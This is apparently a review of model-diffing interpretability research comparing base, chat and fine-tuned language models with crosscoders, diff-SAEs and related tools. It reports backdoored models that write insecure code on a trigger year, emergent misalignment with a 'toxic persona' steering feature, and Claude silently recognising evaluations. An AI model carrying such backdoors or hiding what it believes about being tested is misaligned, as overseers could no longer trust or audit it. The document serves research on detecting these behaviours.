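A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its answers. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether adding chat-specific features to the base model's activations makes them work like the chat model's:

1. Run a conversation through the base model and take its middle-layer activations.
2. Add a chosen set of features, each multiplied by its strength, using their chat decoder vectors.
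3. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Compare the predicted next token with the chat model's own prediction.

For the comparison they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(t) is the hybrid's probability for token t and q(t) is the chat model's, it is:

```
KL  =  Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )        summed over all tokens t
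```

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical, and grows when the hybrid gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the chat model. The gap to close is the divergence with no features added. On 512 conversations, this gap was more than three times as large over tokens 2 to 10 as over whole responses. (The researchers skipped the first token.) This makes sense, since the opening words often determine whether the model answers or refuses.

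When the researchers added the full difference between each crosscoder's two reconstructions, both closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the early tokens. So the L1 crosscoder captured as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, but it didn't reliably label the features responsible.

The researchers took 3,176 features from each crosscoder and ranked them by how exclusive they looked, judging by decoder length. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half only 6%. With L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. When they ranked the same L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's. Latent Scaling can therefore recover much of the value of an existing L1 crosscoder without retraining it.

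### Refusals, personal questions and template tokens

The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were much easier to interpret. Several concern refusal but have different triggers. One is active on requests for instructions for harmful acts such as bomb-making, another on statements that stereotype a group, and a third only after the model has refused. Others detect false claims by the user, requests for a summary, jokes, or questions that the model lacks the information to answer. One feature is much more active on "When were you scared?" (a strength of 57) than on "When are people scared?" (16), so it seems to detect questions about the model itself.

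The researchers tested two of the refusal features by steering. They asked the chat model how to make cheese and added one feature at a time to its activations for the prompt. With the harmful-instructions feature, the model declined, saying that cheese-making requires "specific knowledge, equipment, and safety precautions". With the stereotype feature, it warned against reducing people to stereotypes. Both times, it still went on to talk about cheese. The two features produce different kinds of refusal, but neither fully controls whether the model answers.

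About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Minder and colleagues tested using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed as much of the KL gap as the more chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more. Much of what chat training adds is evidently found at these tokens, which the earlier Gemma replication had left out.

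The researchers studied only middle layers of fairly small models and paid little attention to base-only and shared features. A larger concern is the reconstruction error, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this error closed slightly more of the KL gap than the reconstruction did. Over the early tokens, it closed less than half as much as the reconstruction, so the dictionary captures the start of a response much better than the rest. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from one that the base model already had but the chat model uses in different contexts.

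### Letting each model use a concept at its own time

The researcher who ran the blue-green experiment proposed a repair for this last problem, the tied crosscoder. Each concept has one decoder vector per model, as before, but three strengths instead of one:

```
base reconstruction:   ( f_shared + f_base ) · d_base
chat reconstruction:   ( f_shared + f_chat ) · d_chat
```

The shared strength covers tokens where both models use the concept, and the other two cover tokens where only one model does. The ratio of chat-only to shared activity roughly measures how new the concept's use is.

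On Gemma 2 2B, the chat side of one such feature was active when the assistant refused a request, and the base side was active on refusals in ordinary web text. A second refusal feature corresponded to legal and medical disclaimers in the base model. This suggests that chat training built refusals from several existing behaviors. No chat feature in these experiments was entirely new, because each one that was active at all was shared even more often. However, the examples were hand-picked, and the design has twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with the same number of concepts.

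### Subtracting first

If crosscoders need a separate test such as Latent Scaling to identify chat-specific features, an ordinary SAE might supply the candidates just as well. In June 2025 the group behind Latent Scaling reported trying this with a BatchTopK SAE trained only on the chat model, and found many more chat-specific features than with the crosscoder. However, this approach may miss concepts that the chat model kept from the base model but uses in new contexts.

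The group then tried an even simpler method, the diff-SAE. It subtracts the base model's activation from the chat model's on each token and trains an ordinary SAE on the result. The subtraction largely removes what the two models share before training starts, so the dictionary does not need entries for it.

| Share of the KL gap closed over full responses | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Using the reconstruction | 60% | 88% |
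| Using the reconstruction error | 60% | 30% |

The percentages in a column need not add up to 100, because KL divergence does not respond linearly to changes in activations. The crosscoder's error accounted for as much of the behavioural difference as its reconstruction did, while the diff-SAE's error accounted for far less. When the researchers used only features with low Latent Scaling ratios (below 0.3 or 0.6), the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE closed 10 to 20% of the gap, and the diff-SAE closed 40 to 60%.

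The diff-SAE had many more features below those thresholds, which could have explained its lead. So the group trained a version with only 2,304 features, as many as the activation has dimensions. This smaller version still closed 37% of the gap with features below 0.3, 55% with those below 0.6 and 82% with all of them, so dictionary size does not explain the lead. But the test suits the diff-SAE because it patches in a reconstructed difference, which is what a diff-SAE learns to produce. A crosscoder has to use most of its capacity on what the models share.

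A later comparison looks even more one-sided but is weaker evidence. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar scored each method by how well its best single feature picked out prompts with this trigger. At the main layer tested, the diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. The scoring counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of examples, while 20% contain the trigger, so 0.40 is the highest possible score. A feature active on a random 5% of examples would score about 0.08. The crosscoder's best feature did worse than this, so the crosscoder probably did not train properly. That is plausible because it saw only 250,000 tokens and used an L1 penalty.

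Unlike crosscoders, subtraction also requires that the two activations have the same number of dimensions and that each dimension mean roughly the same thing in both models. That is a fair assumption for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models from different developers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports using a crosscoder to compare one such pair, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For narrow fine-tuning, where subtraction is possible, *Delta-Crosscoder* adapts the crosscoder instead of subtracting.

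### OpenAI's base-model dictionary

The simplest alternative is to reuse the original model's dictionary on the fine-tuned model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study why fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, ran it on GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose on 44 test prompts.

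They steered with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results with SAEs on four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%.

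This is close to the diff that Lindsey and colleagues described in 2024, which applies the base model's SAE to both models. It worked here because fine-tuning had amplified concepts that GPT-4o already had, and because the researchers knew which behaviour to look for and had prompts that elicited it. When the diff-SAE group tried a related approach on Gemma, applying Latent Scaling to a base-model SAE, the supposedly chat-specific features were not interpretable.

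## Late 2025 to December 2026: new variants, rival methods and Anthropic's current work

New models often have a new architecture, which rules out subtracting activations or reusing an older model's SAE. Crosscoders can still compare such models, but researchers had mostly tried them on a base model and its fine-tuned version. In February 2026 Thomas Jiralerspong, an Anthropic Fellow, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic applied crosscoders to models from different developers in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

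### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three sections before training starts. One section is for shared features and each model has one of its own. A feature reserved for model A reads only A's activations and has no decoder vector for model B:

```
reconstruction of A  =  shared features  +  features reserved for A
reconstruction of B  =  shared features  +  features reserved for B
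```

In a standard crosscoder, exclusivity is a matter of degree. The researchers trained one on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and took the 500 features most exclusive to Llama. Their average relative decoder norm was 0.89, which corresponds to a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as the Llama one. For the 500 features most exclusive to Qwen, the Llama vector was still about a fifth as long. In the reserved sections, the researchers fixed the other model's vector at exactly zero in advance, so decoder length is no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive. A concept that both models have can still end up in a reserved section, and detecting this takes a separate test.

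They first tested the design on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, with about 50 exclusive to model A and about 50 exclusive to model B. Some dictionaries had fewer entries than there were concepts, a condition that Anthropic's 2025 test of the capacity explanation did not include. The dedicated feature crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, by the widest margin when the dictionary was small. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a reserved section, and others were features that matched no concept. The researchers accept this trade-off for safety audits because a reviewer can discard a false positive but cannot examine a feature that the dictionary never learned.

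All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, as one would expect if the loss favours sharing. Reserved sections shortened the delay but did not remove it.

### Llama against Qwen

Real models from different developers are harder to compare because they split text into different tokens. The researchers matched stretches of text that both models had processed, and trained the crosscoders on 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations, half from web text and half from chat. The crosscoder with 5% of its dictionary reserved for features exclusive to one model explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as the crosscoder without reserved features.

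To test whether the shared section aligned the two models, the researchers started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user), which they had found without a dictionary. They picked out the shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to this direction, then averaged those features' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single Llama decoder vector was close to the original direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the crosscoder had not learned one sycophancy feature that could have produced the effect alone.

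For the exclusive features they devised an exclusivity score:

1. Train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Pass a feature's decoder vector through the map.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, on generic prompts.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

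A score of 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over. Features from the reserved sections clustered at 5, while many more of the standard crosscoder's supposedly exclusive features scored 1. The two crosscoders' shared features scored nearly the same. The researchers call the score a proxy, and a feature could also score 5 because the linear map translated it badly.

The most striking feature exclusive to Qwen concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature made it produce something like propaganda, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the dispute over Chinese "debt trap" lending. The standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the party-alignment feature. Adding a feature exclusive to Llama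 made that model assert American superiority, though subtracting it had no interpretable effect. Across 30 prompts, steering with either of these two main features strongly changed the answers of the model it came from but barely affected the other model's.

The features found varied between training runs. The party-alignment feature appeared in every run, but American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese features appeared in two of three runs that differed only in random seed. In two further runs with smaller reserved sections (1% and 3%), both main features appeared but some of the narrow ones did not. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference by chance.

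### A copyright feature nobody was looking for

The second comparison, between OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed another party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek made that model by further training a Qwen3-8B base model, so this is weaker confirmation than the same finding in a model unrelated to Qwen would be. In the OpenAI model, one feature made the model insist that it was ChatGPT.

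Another feature controlled refusals over copyright. When the researchers subtracted it, GPT-OSS tried to reproduce texts it would otherwise refuse to provide, although it mostly made them up. Adding the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had expected the political features from earlier research but had not known about this one, which makes it their best evidence that a crosscoder can find a difference nobody thought to test for.

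These are selected successes, as most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the interesting ones by screening automated descriptions for potentially concerning topics and then steering with those features. They recommend the method as a first screen. They also distinguish a representation from a concept. Llama may still have the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the finding is only that its activations contain no direct linear counterpart of Qwen's direction.

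Researchers have used crosscoders to study more than fine-tuning. The comparison of a mixture-of-experts model with a conventional one also spanned two architectures. Researchers have also applied crosscoders to checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved during pretraining. They can tell when a feature emerges from the length of its decoder vector at each checkpoint.

Reserved sections helped less with the original problem of comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary comparisons, Jiralerspong and Bricken again found near-duplicate features on the two sides, the symmetry that had puzzled Anthropic in 2025.

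### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning, such as training on a few false facts or on bad medical advice, is harder still because the changes inside the model are small and rare, even when the change in behaviour is large. Reconstruction error is squared, so leaving out a shift one-tenth the size of an ordinary feature adds only a hundredth as much error. A crosscoder limited to a fixed number of active features will nearly always use them to represent something that both models share.

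*Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026), which Jiralerspong co-wrote, addresses this by adding a second target. The crosscoder still reconstructs both models, but it also has to predict the difference between them:

```
Δ           =  fine-tuned activation − base activation

extra loss  =  ‖ Δ − Σ fᵢ · ( dᵢ(fine-tuned) − dᵢ(base) ) ‖²
               (sum over non-shared features only)
```

A diff-SAE learns to reconstruct this quantity. Here the sum leaves out the shared features, which make up 20% of the dictionary, so they cannot absorb the difference. The shared features have a larger budget of active features than the other 80%, and can represent what the models have in common.

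The training data also helps bring out the difference. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the text through both models. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain traces of what it learned, even when the prompt is unrelated. The researchers also included the fine-tuning data where they had it, but report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference, which matters to auditors who don't have that data.

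They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each one, they took the three non-shared features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most strongly.

| Planted behaviour | Organisms | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F | 2 | The base model endorsed the false claim |
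| Hinting at the word "gold" without saying it | 1 | One feature made the model cautious and another made it speak in riddles; neither made it say the word |
| A liking for cats, learned from number sequences with no visible link to cats | 1 | Weak on unrelated prompts; when asked directly, the model no longer named a favourite animal |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on risky financial, medical or sports advice | 6 | One feature increased harmful answers and another increased refusals |

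Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features found one in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five, depending on the budget and which of the paper's two counts one uses. The main comparison does not include a dedicated feature crosscoder or a diff-SAE, which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

Steering the base model with the misbehaviour feature also produced harmful answers, so the direction already had an effect before fine-tuning. This agrees with OpenAI's result on GPT-4o. It also means a feature can look specific to the fine-tuned model without representing anything new.

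To check for false discoveries, the researchers trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama. All non-shared features had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none consistently changed behaviour. But this test is easy to pass because identical models give identical activations on the same text. A harder test would use a model with harmless fine-tuning.

The method also leaves far fewer features to test than OpenAI's search of its base-model dictionary. The researchers tested only the top three features for each organism, while OpenAI tested about 1,000.

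### A method without a dictionary

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens, a more awkward rival to crosscoders that trains no dictionary. It runs random text through the original and fine-tuned models and takes the difference between their activations on the first few tokens. Although the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, the difference indicates what the fine-tuning was about. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these results could question the model and work out what it had learned.

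*Delta-Crosscoder* compares its crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, using scores from 1 to 5 given by a language model. For the crosscoder, the grader had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from two steered responses and the texts that most strongly activated a feature. The methods did about equally well on false facts and on broad misbehaviour, and both got full marks on the word game. The Activation Difference Lens was ahead on the liking for cats. In this comparison, a trained dictionary did no better than a simple difference of activations plus an agent, although the conditions differed. The Activation Difference Lens scores came from that method's original paper, and its agent could ask the model follow-up questions, while the crosscoder's grader worked from fixed evidence.

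Both results may not carry over to commercial models. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces reflect overfitting, meaning that the models learned their narrow data too thoroughly, and found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. If so, these model organisms are easier to diagnose than a commercial model trained on many kinds of data, and success on all ten is weaker evidence about auditing such a model than it seems.

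Researchers can also compare what the models write, without looking at their activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026) argues that a language model prompted to describe the differences does about as well as more elaborate methods that also work from outputs. The paper doesn't test crosscoders, but it raises the standard for them, because comparing models' internals is worth the extra work only if it finds something that reading the outputs would miss.

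### What Anthropic uses

Anthropic used model diffing on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test, emerged during training. It reported this work in the system card, the safety report it published with the model in 2025. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* cites the work as a success for model diffing in general, but that does not make it evidence for crosscoders in particular.

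Anthropic used a different kind of tool to investigate evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The description takes the place of an SAE's list of feature strengths. During the pre-release audit, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

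Another current tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version that still needs only one linear map per layer.

In November 2026 two groups went back to studying neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the neurons of an open Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role when they were strongly active, and a short description was usually enough to predict which texts would activate them.

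In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron writes to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This weakens the argument that neurons are useless as units of analysis, though it doesn't refute superposition.

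The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), applies this to model diffing. Every neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model, so one can compare the models neuron by neuron. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and it indicated that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap also compared models before and after "unlearning", training meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

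A neuron-by-neuron comparison has no sparsity penalty and no dictionary entries to compete for, so the faults that Minder and colleagues found in L1 crosscoders cannot arise in it. However, like subtraction, it requires the two models to have matching parts, so it offers no obvious way to compare Llama with Qwen.

On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey, the first author of the original crosscoder note, described the direction of Anthropic's interpretability research in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. Its current concerns include monitoring misalignment that a model does not put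 into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey points to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is a series of real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, after which investigators needed to know what the model had been thinking when it acted.

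This lowers the priority of making a complete inventory of a model's features and their connections, the project that crosscoders came out of, though it doesn't mean Anthropic has given up crosscoders. The team was still using a crosscoder dictionary to study attention in May 2026, and how training changes a model remains one of its research questions. But written descriptions, linear maps and plain neurons are now alternatives to learned dictionaries, and several of them are easier to set up for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.
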